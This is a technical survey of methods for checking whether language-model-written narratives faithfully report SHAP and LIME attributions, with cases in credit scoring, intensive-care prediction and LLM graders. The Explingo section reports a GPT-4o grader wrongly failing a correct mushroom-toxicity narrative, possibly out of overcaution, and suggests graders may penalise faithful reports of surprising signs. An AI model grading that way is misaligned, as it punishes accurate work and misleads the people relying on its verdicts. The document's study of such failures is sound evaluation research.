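Claude did well under the Basic Design partly because it was free to change the wording. In the football narrative, it numbered the factors, from the "second most impactful" down to "the fourth factor", and the extractor no longer had trouble with the ranks. Under the Critic Design, Claude was told only to move sentences, so the vague wording stayed.

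Numbering the factors also helps human readers in at least one respect. The words "slightly" and "minor" did not show which factor came second, and the original prompt had asked for clear ranks. But numbering brings the text closer to the kind of description that narratives were meant to replace. Review can also make prose more repetitive. When Musicco and colleagues added a simple review loop to a single-prompt system, the share of repeated three-word sequences rose from 0.238 to 0.362, although their full system, which also has a loop, stayed at 0.129 or below.

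Near-ties, such as account balance and previous loans in the loan table, are a bigger problem. A narrative that calls them "the second most important factor" and "the third most important factor" gets a perfect rank score. Saying that they "counted about equally" in the applicant's favour is more informative, but the extractor still has to put one first. If it picks the wrong one, the loop sends the narrative back, and the generator's easiest fix is to replace "counted about equally" with the less informative ranking.

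*PONTE* (2026) requires its generator to tag quantities such as feature values and SHAP attributions, so a program can compare them with the originals, within a set tolerance, without interpreting the numbers. Tags could also carry ranks, but the program would then check the tag and not the sentence, and the generator could still call a factor "most critical" after tagging it as second.

He and Martens did not test the revised narratives on readers, so it is unknown whether people understand them better. Better understanding would not guarantee better decisions either. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people were less accurate with charts of SHAP or LIME attributions than with the raw data alone, and asks whether written explanations have the same problem.

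## A rule-based check of credit-risk explanations

The Antwerp scores depend on a language model to read each narrative, and that model makes mistakes. In August 2026, Pratama and Tseng proposed three simpler checks for explanations of loan decisions, which they say need no model calls, labelled data or human reviewer. An explanation from their own credit-scoring system failed all three.

### The pipeline and the checks

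The system estimates the probability that a borrower will default. For each applicant, it computes SHAP and LIME attributions, puts them on a common scale, averages them and keeps the four largest, called "drivers". It then prompts phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that Microsoft released in 2023, to write an explanation of two or three sentences. The prompt lists each driver with a signed number and the words "increases risk" or "decreases risk", along with the applicant's raw data and the features that matter most across all applicants.

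Four drivers carry 72.3% of an applicant's total attribution on average, so phi-2 writes its explanation without the other 27.7%.

The checks apply just as well to the loan narrative from earlier:

| Check | Requirement | Loan narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | every feature named was among the drivers supplied | passes |
| Direction | every stated direction matches the attribution's sign | fails on years in job |
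| Coverage | the text names the largest driver | passes |

The membership check detects invented features, such as a criminal record, which the Antwerp formula ignores. But the three checks miss the swapped ranks and the false account balance of 510, because none of them tests rank or value. A narrative that mentions only the 48-month loan passes all three. Pratama and Tseng fairly describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

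### The audited case

The applicant is 34, rents, earns $92,000 a year and wants to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The system predicts a 94% probability of default. According to phi-2, the risk is high because of the applicant's age, income and home ownership status, and the venture purpose raises it further.

| Feature | Attribution | Effect on risk in the table | Effect on risk in the narrative |
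|---|---|---|---|
| Requested amount | +0.3297 | raises | not mentioned |
| Venture purpose | −0.0720 | lowers | raises |
| Income | −0.0569 | lowers | raises |
| Age | −0.0092 | lowers | raises |

The narrative omits the requested amount, although its attribution is roughly three times that of the next largest driver and a loan equal to a year's income is the obvious reason for concern. Of the four directions in the narrative, only the one for home ownership is correct, so the sign accuracy is 0.25.

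Age also fails the membership check, because it was not among the four drivers. Phi-2 probably took the age from the applicant's raw data, which Pratama and Tseng's prompt template includes, although they describe age as a feature that phi-2 was never given. The prompt also asks for a comparison with typical cases, which is hard to write without going beyond the four drivers.

They blame the reversed signs on what phi-2 had learned about credit in training, much as Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues did with their flipped tables. That could account for age and the venture purpose, but not for income, because people usually believe that a high income lowers risk, and the table showed the same. A simpler possibility is that phi-2 had to justify a "high" rating and presented every factor it mentioned as a reason for it. Nobody has tested either explanation.

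In a real refusal, these errors could have legal consequences. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains that American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. A notice based on this narrative would omit the main reason and list three factors that counted in the applicant's favour.

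Still, this is one narrative by a small, old model, and it doesn't establish an error rate. Pratama and Tseng acknowledge this and propose scoring several hundred narratives next. Larger models have done better on a related task. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash a ranking of features from a lending model, and under strict output rules they almost always returned the correct top features. That result is evidence about membership and coverage, but much less so about direction in free prose.

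### Reading direction without a model

Comparing two signs doesn't require a language model, but the sign first has to be extracted from the text. This is easy for the venture purpose, which the narrative says "increases the risk". For age, income and home ownership, the narrative says only that the risk is high "due to" them, so a program needs a rule for that phrase and for every other phrase with the same meaning. Such rules can fail badly, as in the keyword program of Musicco and colleagues, which misread nearly every sign in one system's texts.

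Identifying which features the narrative mentions also takes care. The audited narrative mentions a "venture loan", so a simple search for "loan" would wrongly count the loan amount as mentioned. The table has separate entries for renting and owning a home, and the narrative's phrase "home ownership status" could refer to either. The audit matches the phrase to renting and marks owning as not mentioned.

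One solution is to fix the wording in advance. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a system for explaining image classifiers, adds up the Shapley values for each type of shape in the picture, selects up to three types that support the prediction, and inserts them into set phrases. It uses no language model that could reverse a sign. But the text omits every shape that counted against the prediction, so its faithfulness is selective. Pratama and Tseng recommend using a template when a narrative fails their checks, which helps only if the checks detect the failure.

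The signs in the attribution table are also a problem. Pratama and Tseng write that their averaging step uses magnitudes and discards signs, yet the drivers in the prompt and the audit have signs. The signs must therefore be added back after averaging, and their source matters whenever SHAP and LIME disagree. Suppose SHAP gives a feature +0.10 and LIME gives it −0.08. The average magnitude is 0.09, which looks like a strong driver, but the average of the signed values is only +0.01. A direction check that relied on the 0.09 would enforce a sign that one of the two methods contradicts.

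### When SHAP and LIME disagree

SHAP and LIME can give opposite signs even when both are computed correctly. In the loan example, SHAP gives the applicant's two years in a job +0.010, because two is below average. If LIME uses the number of years directly, it returns the slope, which is negative because more years mean less risk. The sentence "two years in the job counted against this applicant" would have a sign accuracy of 1 against the SHAP table and 0 against the LIME table.

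A software setting can determine which of these answers LIME gives. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, notes that the standard LIME software divides each numerical feature into four ranges by default and estimates the effect of being in the applicant's range. This default would normally make the sign positive again for this applicant, because people in the lowest range have a higher risk than everyone else. Patel turned the default off, so LIME estimated slopes instead.

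Pratama and Tseng compared the methods' overall rankings of the 17 features in their credit model:

| Comparison of SHAP and LIME | Result |
|---|---|
| Features shared by the two top tens | 8 |
| Features shared by the two top threes | 1 |
| Kendall's tau for the 8 shared features | 0.43 (p = 0.18) |
| LIME's first feature (owning a home) | 11th in SHAP |
| SHAP's first feature (loan as a share of income) | 3rd in LIME |

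The methods share eight features, only about two more than two random sets of ten from 17 would share on average. A tau of 0.43 means the methods put 20 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order and eight in the opposite order. The p-value means that two unrelated orderings would produce a tau at least this far from zero about 18% of the time. With only eight features, this is weak evidence of agreement, but it is not evidence that the orderings are unrelated.

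These are averages over many applicants, so they don't show how much disagreement there is for any one person. The general pattern also appears in other models. On German Credit, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that several versions of SHAP had the same ten leading features, while LIME shared only six of them.

Pratama and Tseng concede that averaging the two sets of scores doesn't produce a consensus, since the combined ranking may match neither method. They suggest combining the sets of features and leaving out the order when the methods agree on which features matter but not on their order.

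Tests of which table is closer to the model can also conflict. Shanklin and colleagues compare two common tests for a set of chosen features. Sufficiency measures whether those features alone keep the model's output where it was, and comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when they are removed. Suppose a model adds the same penalty whether an applicant has a missed payment, a very short credit history or both, and this applicant has both. An explanation that names only the missed payment does well on sufficiency, because the missed payment alone triggers the penalty, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the short history still triggers it once the missed payment is removed.

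Which factor ranks as the largest driver can depend on the attribution method. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination. Past delinquency independently adds 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so delinquency ranks first. But correcting the credit history alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting the delinquency would. A narrative that names only delinquency and inquiries therefore passes the coverage check against the Shapley table but fails it against a table of single corrections. The second table may be more useful to an applicant who wants to know which credit file entry to check for errors.

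### Differences between applicants and noise

Pratama and Tseng also report that the signs in their table are unstable. Across 100 applicants, the attribution of income had its more common sign in only 53% of cases, compared with 59% for the loan amount and 79% for the loan as a share of income. They describe the direction for income as close to a coin flip and give this as part of the reason the narrative failed.

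But the 53% compares different applicants, whose attributions ought to differ. The paper mentions one legitimate reason, that the effect of income may depend on the size of the loan. An even simpler reason is that in a linear model, as with years in job, the sign depends only on whether the applicant is above or below average. If half the applicants were on each side, the share would be 50% even without noise. The 53% is a good reason not to say that income raises risk in general, but it doesn't make the sign for this applicant unreliable.

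Measuring noise requires rerunning the explanation method on the same applicant and model. Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with an applicant from the German Credit dataset. The first SHAP run attributes the refusal mainly to credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length. The second attributes it to savings, checking account and credit history. Narratives based on these two runs could each match their own table perfectly and still have no leading feature in common.

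Hwang and colleagues found that uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but some rankings also changed a great deal for confident predictions (above 90% or below 10%). The 94% prediction in the audited case therefore doesn't mean that its table was stable.

LIME tends to be noisier than SHAP. When Patel explained the same 120 people from a census dataset, the median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, at the sample sizes used. LIME's stability also depends heavily on its settings. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) ran LIME ten times on one borrower in a credit model and, with poorly chosen settings, got a different explanation each time. Better settings gave a stable explanation.

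Several kinds of variation are easy to confuse:

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different attribution means |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | model and method | usually a real difference between people |
| Explanation method | applicant and model | often an answer to a different question |
| Random sample used by the method | applicant, model and method | noise in the estimate |
| Training run | applicant, data and method | a different model, even if it is equally accurate |
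| Preparation of the data | applicant and trained model | a different input to the model |

The last row can matter more than the noise between reruns. Patel replaced each person's exact age with one of three representative ages before passing it to the trained model. In one version, the typical change in SHAP's attribution for age was 59 times the change between reruns, although the predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people. The three leading features typically stayed the same, so a narrative that named them would still be right, but a claim about how much age mattered might be wrong.

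### Adding uncertainty to the table

Sampling noise is the easiest of these to report, because repeated runs or standard formulas give a margin of error for each attribution. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use such margins to test ranks. Their procedure tests whether the first feature is reliably ahead of all the others, then whether the second is reliably ahead of the rest, and so on until a test fails. The ranks confirmed before that point are all correct with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

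Suppose every attribution in the loan table has a standard error of 0.006. Loan length, at 0.135, is far ahead of the other features, so its first place is secure. Account balance and previous loans have magnitudes of 0.060 and 0.058, and the test for second place gives a p-value of about 0.81, so the procedure stops after one rank. However, a separate test for sets confirms that these three features rank ahead of years in job.

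The swapped ranks in the loan narrative would then no longer count as an error, because the table can't establish the correct order. The sign of years in job would also be doubtful, because its attribution of +0.010 has a 95% interval from about −0.002 to +0.022. The feature may have no effect or even a slightly favourable one. A direction check could skip that sign, and a generator could leave out years in job or say that it made little difference. The balance of 510 would still count as an error.

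Variation from retraining is harder to include in the interval. Hwang and colleagues found that on small datasets such as German Credit, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than resampling for SHAP did. An interval based only on SHAP's sampling would therefore be too narrow for a lender that regularly retrains its model. Sarpong and Commey consider it an open question how attributions should reflect this kind of uncertainty.

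Two methods can disagree even when both give narrow intervals. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) introduced versions of LIME and SHAP that attach an interval to each attribution, and proved that the interval's width shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows. With enough samples, SHAP would give a value very close to +0.010 for years in job, and LIME would give a negative slope with an equally narrow interval.

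## Measuring magnitude in a clinical explanation system

The checks so far test whether a narrative gets the order, directions and feature values right, but not whether it conveys how much each feature mattered. Despite its name, value accuracy doesn't test this either. For loan length, it compares the 48 months in the text with the 48 in the table and doesn't use the attribution of +0.135. Magnitude affects the Antwerp scores only through rank, and loan length would still rank first if its attribution were +0.061 or +0.600.

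In 2024, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues left open whether a narrative should give the SHAP values or "simply convey order of importance". The November 2026 audit in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* still scores only feature value, sign and rank, and for coverage it records only whether the text mentions a feature. In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) took a step towards measuring magnitude by calculating how much of the total attribution belongs to the features a narrative mentions.

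### The system and its coverage score

NEURON predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. The data cover 13,659 intensive-care stays, 2,103 of which ended in death. The models use 18 clinical measurements, such as age, urine output and blood oxygen, and information from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of medical terms. That information includes an embedding, a list of 32 numbers that summarizes the patient's medical codes. The individual numbers have no meaning that a narrative could explain.

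The generator, Qwen2.5 14B, receives the SHAP results, clinical thresholds from the medical literature and the patient's notes. Its prompt forbids mentioning SHAP, attributions or coefficients, so the text can't give an attribution as a number. In a sample narrative, the closing paragraph lists kidney problems, low oxygen and respiratory failure without indicating which contributed most to the prediction. Choosing which features to mention is therefore one of the few ways the text can convey magnitude.

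If *M* is the set of features that the narrative mentions and *D* is the set of features that count, the score is:

$$\text{Mass coverage} = \frac{\sum_{j \in D \cap M} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in D} |\phi_j|}$$

*D* contains every feature with an absolute attribution of at least 0.01, except the embedding, so the denominator doesn't cover the whole table. A narrative could score 1 without accounting for the embedding at all, even if the embedding had a large influence on the prediction. In the loan table, years in job (+0.010) only just meets the cutoff.

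### Coverage of 0.942

Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated 30 narratives and found an average coverage of 0.942, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.925 to 0.959. All 30 used the same patient data and SHAP values, so the interval describes variation between reruns of one explanation, not between patients.

The design made a high score likely. A program, not the language model, chose the main features using the same 0.01 cutoff that defines *D*, wrote the passages about them, and put those passages in the prompt. Qwen mostly had to keep those passages. The result is good evidence that this pipeline preserves the important features, but not that a language model would choose them unaided.

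The missing 0.058 is also hard to interpret. Chandrasekaran and colleagues wrote every narrative from one fixed set of SHAP values but scored each against a newly sampled set. The features mentioned hardly changed across the 30 narratives, so the variation in coverage must come mostly from the new samples. Some apparent omissions may be features that passed the cutoff only in the new sample.

The same mismatch affects their completeness score of 0.718, which is the share of required features for which the narrative gives the name, the value and the correct direction. If a feature's sign changed in the new sample, a narrative that matched its own table would still fail on that feature.

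Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report "human-aligned" scores, although these came from a language model, gpt-oss-20b, and not from people:

| | SHAP values written out as text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The narratives scored much better overall, but the two formats were practically equal on faithfulness. The narratives' advantage came from the other three scores, so it isn't evidence that they report the attributions more accurately.

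### Mentioned, but wrong

A feature counts as covered once the text mentions it, even if the stated sign, value or size is wrong. The loan narrative mentions all four features, so its coverage is 1, despite the false account balance and the reversed sign for years in job. Its completeness would be 0.50, because only loan length and previous loans have both the right value and direction.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues saw more dangerous errors with a smaller generator, Gemma 3 4B. In some runs, the text described a patient as receiving dopamine and dobutamine, two drugs that support the heart, when the patient was receiving neither. If those features were in *D*, the false statements would have raised the coverage score.

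Coverage is much better at detecting omissions, which the Antwerp formula handles badly. The absolute attributions in the loan table add up to 0.263, so leaving out loan length reduces coverage to 0.128/0.263, or 0.487:

| Features mentioned | Share of the four features | Mass coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 1 |
| All except years in job | 0.75 | 0.962 |
| All except loan length | 0.75 | 0.487 |
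| Only loan length | 0.25 | 0.513 |

Mentioning loan length alone gives a higher score than mentioning the other three features together. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), Pratama and Tseng's credit paper, checks narratives for the largest driver. That check would also catch the missing loan length, but it can only pass or fail a narrative.

A writer can always get full coverage by listing every feature, so *Constructing Natural Language Explanations via Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) balances coverage against brevity. It defines almost the same measure for text classifiers, where the features are words. In one film review that a classifier wrongly rated as positive, the phrase "way the story is good" accounted for 27.6% of the positive attribution. That would be a very poor score for NEURON, but it is a lot for five words in a review of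 48.

Feldhus and colleagues therefore compared each explanation with the highest coverage possible in the same number of words. In the loan table, the best three features cover 0.962, so a narrative that names the other three possible features but omits loan length reaches about half the coverage it could.

Their comparison also showed that GPT-3.5 focused less on the most important words than fixed templates did. The classifier sometimes relied on words such as "the" or "at", which look like poor reasons to a reader. This resembles the flipped-table results, except that here GPT-3.5 left out the implausible information instead of reversing it.

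A narrative also shouldn't present every attribution as evidence. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) studies a model that predicts whether people with mild memory and thinking problems will develop Alzheimer's disease. If a patient hasn't had a brain scan, the model may still need a value for it, and SHAP can attribute part of the prediction to whatever value fills the gap.

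Kamalov hid test results from 307 complete patient records and compared five ways of handling the gaps. Depending on the method, the hidden tests received 12% to 23% of the total absolute attribution, and 28% to 45% when four kinds of test were missing. A narrative would score higher on mass coverage for citing those tests. The same could happen in NEURON, which replaces missing measurements with the median. One remedy would be to remove unmeasured features from *D* and check separately that the text says they are missing.

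### Weighting errors by magnitude

Magnitudes can also show how serious an error is. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggested weights but tested none. For sign accuracy, the simplest version gives each feature a weight equal to its absolute attribution:

$$\text{Weighted sign accuracy} = \frac{\sum_j |\phi_j|\,\delta(s_j, s_j^*)}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

As before, δ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a narrative that mentions all four loan features and reverses one sign, the scores would be:

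| Reversed sign | Sign accuracy | Weighted sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Previous loans | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Account balance | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Loan length | 0.75 | 0.49 |

The weighted score reflects much better how badly errors damage the explanation, because telling an applicant that a long loan helped, when it was the main reason for refusal, is far worse than getting the direction of a tiny effect wrong.

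The sums can cover either the features in the narrative or the whole table. The one-sentence narrative about loan length scores 1 with the first option and 0.513 with the second, which counts omitted features as errors. Summing over the whole table combines coverage and direction in one number, but it penalizes omitting a feature as much as making a false statement about it.

For rank errors, it makes more sense to weight each pair of features by the gap between their magnitudes. Weighting by the size of the attributions would still penalize the loan narrative heavily for swapping two features that differ by only 0.002. The six gaps in the loan table add up to 0.377, so the narrative scores 1 − 0.002/0.377, or 0.995. Swapping loan length and account balance instead would give 0.80. Ordinary pairwise rank agreement is 0.83 in both cases.

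Weighting can, however, hide a systematic fault. If a generator always reverses the sign of small attributions that contradict common sense, such as the one for years in job, its weighted sign accuracy could still stay around 0.96 across thousands of applicants. The weighted score is more useful for judging one explanation, and the plain score for finding a generator's recurring errors.

### Checking quoted attributions

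An explanation can convey magnitude more directly by quoting it: "The length of the loan added 14 percentage points to the estimated risk." The table lists 13.5. Most readers would accept 14 as a fair rounding, but a program that requires an exact match would reject it.

The grading instructions in *From XAI to Stories* (2026) ask whether "mentioned numerical values match the provided data", which doesn't settle what counts as a match. The PONTE system allows a set tolerance. There are several ways to choose one, and they disagree even on simple cases:

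| Quoted attribution | Table | Correct to the digits quoted | Within 0.01 | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length, +0.14 | +0.135 | yes | yes | yes |
| Loan length, +0.1 | +0.135 | yes | no | no |
| Previous loans, −0.05 | −0.058 | no | yes | no |
| Years in job, +0.018 | +0.010 | no | yes | no |

A fixed margin of 0.01 is strict for loan length but accepts a figure for years in job that is nearly twice the true value. A percentage margin avoids this problem, but it becomes extremely strict as attributions approach zero. Accepting any correct rounding seems fairest to the writer, though it would allow "+0.1" for anything from 0.05 to 0.15.

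The table's margin of error would be a less arbitrary tolerance. With the standard error of 0.006 from the earlier example, the 95% interval for loan length runs from about 0.123 to 0.147, so a quoted 0.14 would pass and 0.1 would fail. A narrative that gave 0.135 would match the table but suggest more precision than the estimate has.

The scorer also needs the unit. "Added 13.5 percentage points" is correct for loan length, but "raised the risk by 13.5%" could mean an increase from 30% to about 34%. Many SHAP tables use log-odds instead of probabilities. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.

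A credit example in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) shows how the size of attributions depends on their unit. The average score for "bad credit" is 0.30, and the features raise one applicant's score to 0.68. If these scores are probabilities, the attributions add up to 0.38 on the probability scale and 1.60 in log-odds. The effect of NEURON's cutoff of 0.01 also depends on the unit. On the probability scale, 0.01 is a full percentage point, but a 0.01 change in log-odds shifts the probability by at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

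One way to avoid this is to express each attribution as a share of the total. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) divides each absolute Shapley value by the sum of all the absolute values and calls the result "scale free". Loan length's share would be 0.135/0.263, or 51%.

Shares still depend on whether SHAP explains log-odds or probabilities, because the conversion between them is nonlinear. Suppose a model starts at a probability of 50%, and two features add 4 and 2 to the log-odds. The first feature's share is 67% of the total in log-odds. Shapley values calculated from the probabilities are 0.299 and 0.198, so its share is 60%.

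Readers can also easily misunderstand a share. Loan length makes up 51% of the absolute attributions, but its attribution is five times the net increase in risk of 0.027, because the other features mostly cancel it out. "Loan length accounts for 51% of the decision" could make a reader think it explains half of the applicant's extra risk. A checker would have to accept 51% as a share of the absolute attributions and reject it as a share of the change in risk.

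### How strong is "strongly"?

Most narratives use words instead of numbers. In the sample from Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, scoring two goals "significantly boosted" a football team's chances of an award, with an attribution of +0.134. In *FakeSpotter* (2026), which describes a misinformation detector, one feature pushed predictions "strongly" towards misinformation, with attributions above +2.5 in some cases.

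The second figure is in log-odds, so it isn't meaningfully 19 times the first. An increase of 2.5 multiplies the odds by about 12. That raises a probability from 50% to 92%, but from 1% to only 11%. Whether "strongly" fairly describes both changes depends on what the reader takes it to mean.

Even with the units settled, checking an intensity word requires something to compare the attribution with. An attribution of +0.135 is large compared with the others in the loan table, but it would be modest next to one of +0.500. It might also be small or large compared with what loan length usually contributes for other applicants. A scorer that uses shares of the total will score the word differently from one that uses percentage points.

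These two standards conflict in an example from He and Martens. Their coherence agent suggested deleting "slightly" from the description of a student's most influential factor, but the most influential factor can have a small effect. If four attributions were 0.012, 0.011, 0.010 and 0.009, "slightly" would be accurate, and deleting it would remove the only information about size. Without the table, the agent couldn't check this.

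Some systems use fixed labels. *Interpretable machine learning for predicting splitting strength of asphalt concrete* (2026) sorts features into high-, medium- and low-impact groups, which account for 65.5%, 26.5% and 7.9% of the total attribution. These are averages for a whole model, so a feature with a high average impact may hardly affect a particular prediction.

*MorphoSHAP* uses a fixed rule to choose a size adjective, but the adjective describes how much of the image a shape occupies, so a shape described as large could have a small attribution. The templates of Feldhus and colleagues avoid this by mainly expressing order, as in "most important" or "more salient than". The templates use "key", "influential" and "salient" as synonyms, so a scorer shouldn't read a difference in size into the choice between them.

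Kamalov places words that express the narrative's confidence in the prediction on an ordered scale, but doesn't do the same for words that describe the size of an attribution. An ordered scale would suit attributions too, because it doesn't require a number for each word. If a narrative said loan length counted "slightly" and years in job "strongly", but the table gave loan length the larger attribution, a checker could flag the contradiction without deciding where "slightly" ends. It couldn't tell whether "slightly" was right for a feature on its own.

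None of these schemes is a tested conversion between intensity words and attributions. Tabach's result for "slightly" and "somewhat" is a reason for caution, but it came from a language model, not human readers. A direct test would be to give readers a narrative without the table, ask them to divide 100 points among the features, and compare their answers with the actual shares. This would also show how much readers differ, which limits how precisely any scorer can judge the words.

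## Language models as graders of explanations

Phrases like "counted slightly against you" are hard to turn into table entries, and so are invented reasons and misleading emphasis. A language model can instead grade the narrative directly, without an extracted table. It receives the attribution table, the narrative and a rubric (a written description of what each score means), and returns a score or a verdict. This takes less work to set up than extraction and covers more kinds of error, but it is harder to see how the model arrived at its answer.

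### Explingo's four scales

Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, built an early system of this kind. GPT-4o wrote narratives from SHAP tables. The same model, under separate prompts, graded them on three scales, and a formula supplied a fourth:

| Scale | Range | Requirement for full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 or 1 | every value, attribution and direction in the text matches the table |
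| Completeness | 0 to 2 | the text gives every feature with its value and direction (1 if only values or directions are missing, 0 if a feature is missing) |
| Fluency | 0 to 4 | the style matches up to five handwritten examples |
| Conciseness | 0 to 4 | the text stays within a word limit |

For conciseness, the user sets a limit of *m* words per feature. A narrative of *L* words about *F* features gets 4 if it is within the limit and 0 if it is at least twice as long as the limit allows. In between, the grade is:

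$$4\left(2 - \frac{L}{F m}\right)$$

The loan narrative has 36 words and four features, so with a limit of eight words per feature it scores 4 × (2 − 36/32) = 3.5. Its completeness is 1, because it doesn't give the two years in the job. Its accuracy is 0, and would still be 0 if the reversed sign for years in job were its only error. A narrative with one small mistake can therefore get the same accuracy score as one that is wrong throughout. The accuracy scale's definition also leaves out rank.

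Zytek and colleagues planned a middle grade for narratives that are accurate but misleading. They dropped it because it was hard for both people and language models to apply consistently.

The total score multiplies accuracy by 4 and completeness by 2, so that each of the four scales contributes up to 4 points. A false narrative can therefore still get 12 points out of 16. With the basic prompt and no style examples, GPT-4o's narratives averaged only 11.3. The grader rated all of them accurate and complete, but they lost points because they were long and didn't match the desired style. Users can change the weights, but requiring a minimum accuracy score would be safer.

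### Checking the grader against people

Zytek and colleagues tested the accuracy grader on 50 human-labelled narratives, 16 of which had a wrong value or direction. The grader caught 15 of the 16 and accepted 33 of the 34 accurate ones. On another set of 50, its completeness grade matched the human grade for 48.

Agreement is 96% on both scales, but the researchers revised the prompts until agreement on these same narratives reached at least 95%. Agreement on new narratives could be lower.

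The first accuracy prompt asked only how accurate the information was. The grader regularly missed a reversed direction when the numbers were right, and it marked accurate narratives as inaccurate for leaving out some of the values. Adding explicit instructions for both situations helped, as did asking the model to reason step by step.

In the main experiment, a prompt with one handwritten example and three generated ones produced the highest-scoring narratives. They averaged 15.0 out of 16, including 3.8 out of 4 for accuracy. With handwritten examples alone, accuracy scores were between 3.1 and 3.3. The generated examples had to get perfect marks for accuracy, completeness and fluency from the same grader, so part of their advantage may be that they suited the grader.

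Accuracy fell sharply on two of the nine sets of narratives. In one set, which explained predictions about whether PDF files contained malware, every narrative scored 0. The handwritten examples used phrases like "the large metadata size", which Zytek and colleagues think the grader may have treated as errors because it had no information about typical sizes.

The other set was about poisonous mushrooms and averaged 1.76 out of 4. One narrative said that a lack of odour and a broad gill size made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous. Both attributions in the table were positive, so this was correct, but the grader gave it 0. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training made GPT-4o overly cautious about poison.

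Another possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that graders share the bias that the flipped tables of 2024 revealed in generators. In a sample narrative from the same mushroom set, the absence of odour counts as a sign of safety, so a positive attribution is surprising. A grader that relies on its general knowledge could mistake a correct report of a surprising sign for an error. It would then penalize faithful narratives in the cases where faithfulness matters most.

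### A verifier that accepts or rejects

*A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model, the explainer, to write the text and a model from a different family, the verifier, to check it. The verifier checks the text's faithfulness, coherence and completeness, and looks for invented content. It accepts or rejects the text instead of scoring it, and gives a short justification and an error type. The explainer uses the justification to revise a rejected text.

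They tested three fairly small open-weight models, gpt-oss 20B, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Qwen3 30B, on five kinds of explanation. One kind was a heatmap showing which parts of an image influenced a classifier, and a program first converted it into a written description. The verifier used the same general prompt structure for all five kinds, whereas extracting ranks, signs and feature values would need a new design for each.

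To make sure that the tests covered every type of error, Mermigkis and colleagues took valid explanations and inserted errors of six kinds. Applied to a correct version of the loan narrative, with all four features in order, the changes might look like this:

| Inserted error | Example | Effect on the Antwerp scores |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped top feature | account balance comes first and loan length second | rank accuracy falls to 0.50 |
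| Swapped minor feature | years in job comes before previous loans | rank accuracy falls to 0.50 |
| Negated relation | the long loan counts in the applicant's favour | sign accuracy falls to 0.75 |
| Omitted feature | previous loans are missing | rank accuracy falls to 0.67 |
| Invented content | a criminal record raises the risk | none |
| Truncated text | the narrative stops before years in job | none |

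A verifier could catch the last two, which the Antwerp scores miss.

With the full prompt, Qwen3 caught all the inserted errors, gpt-oss caught 96.7% and DeepSeek-R1 caught 40%. These percentages and the F1 scores published with them are consistent with a test on 30 faulty texts and no correct ones. On such a test, a verifier that rejected every text would score 100%.

In the same test, when the prompt's 15-point checklist was removed, Qwen3 and gpt-oss each missed two more of the 30 texts, and DeepSeek-R1 missed five more. A difference of two texts is too small to be sure that the checklist helped Qwen3 and gpt-oss, the two better verifiers.

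### Errors that arise naturally

The more realistic test used errors that the explainers made on their own. Each explainer kept writing until an initial verifier had rejected 200 of its texts. The researchers then labelled every text by hand as faulty or sound, and the other two models judged them:

| Explainer | Verifier | Faulty texts rejected | Sound texts rejected | Faulty share of accepted texts |
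|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Qwen3 | 182 of 209 | 18 of 731 | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss | DeepSeek-R1 | 9 of 209 | 23 of 731 | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss | 181 of 234 | 19 of 486 | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 | 183 of 234 | 80 of 486 | 11.2% |
| Qwen3 | gpt-oss | 170 of 188 | 30 of 271 | 6.9% |
| Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 of 188 | 3 of 271 | 40.7% |

(The paper's definitions of false positives and false negatives are the reverse of the way its results table uses them. The counts here follow the results table, which matches the reported error rates.)

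The best pair was gpt-oss as explainer and Qwen3 as verifier. Qwen3 rejected 182 of the 209 faulty texts (87%). Of the texts it accepted, 3.6% were faulty, compared with 22.2% without a verifier.

This pair blocked 182 of the 209 faulty texts; Qwen3 accepted the other 27. Mermigkis and colleagues say that it blocked 164, but that figure also subtracts the 18 sound texts that Qwen3 rejected. It is the net gain in correct decisions compared with accepting everything. The 18 rejections would lead to extra revisions but wouldn't mislead anyone.

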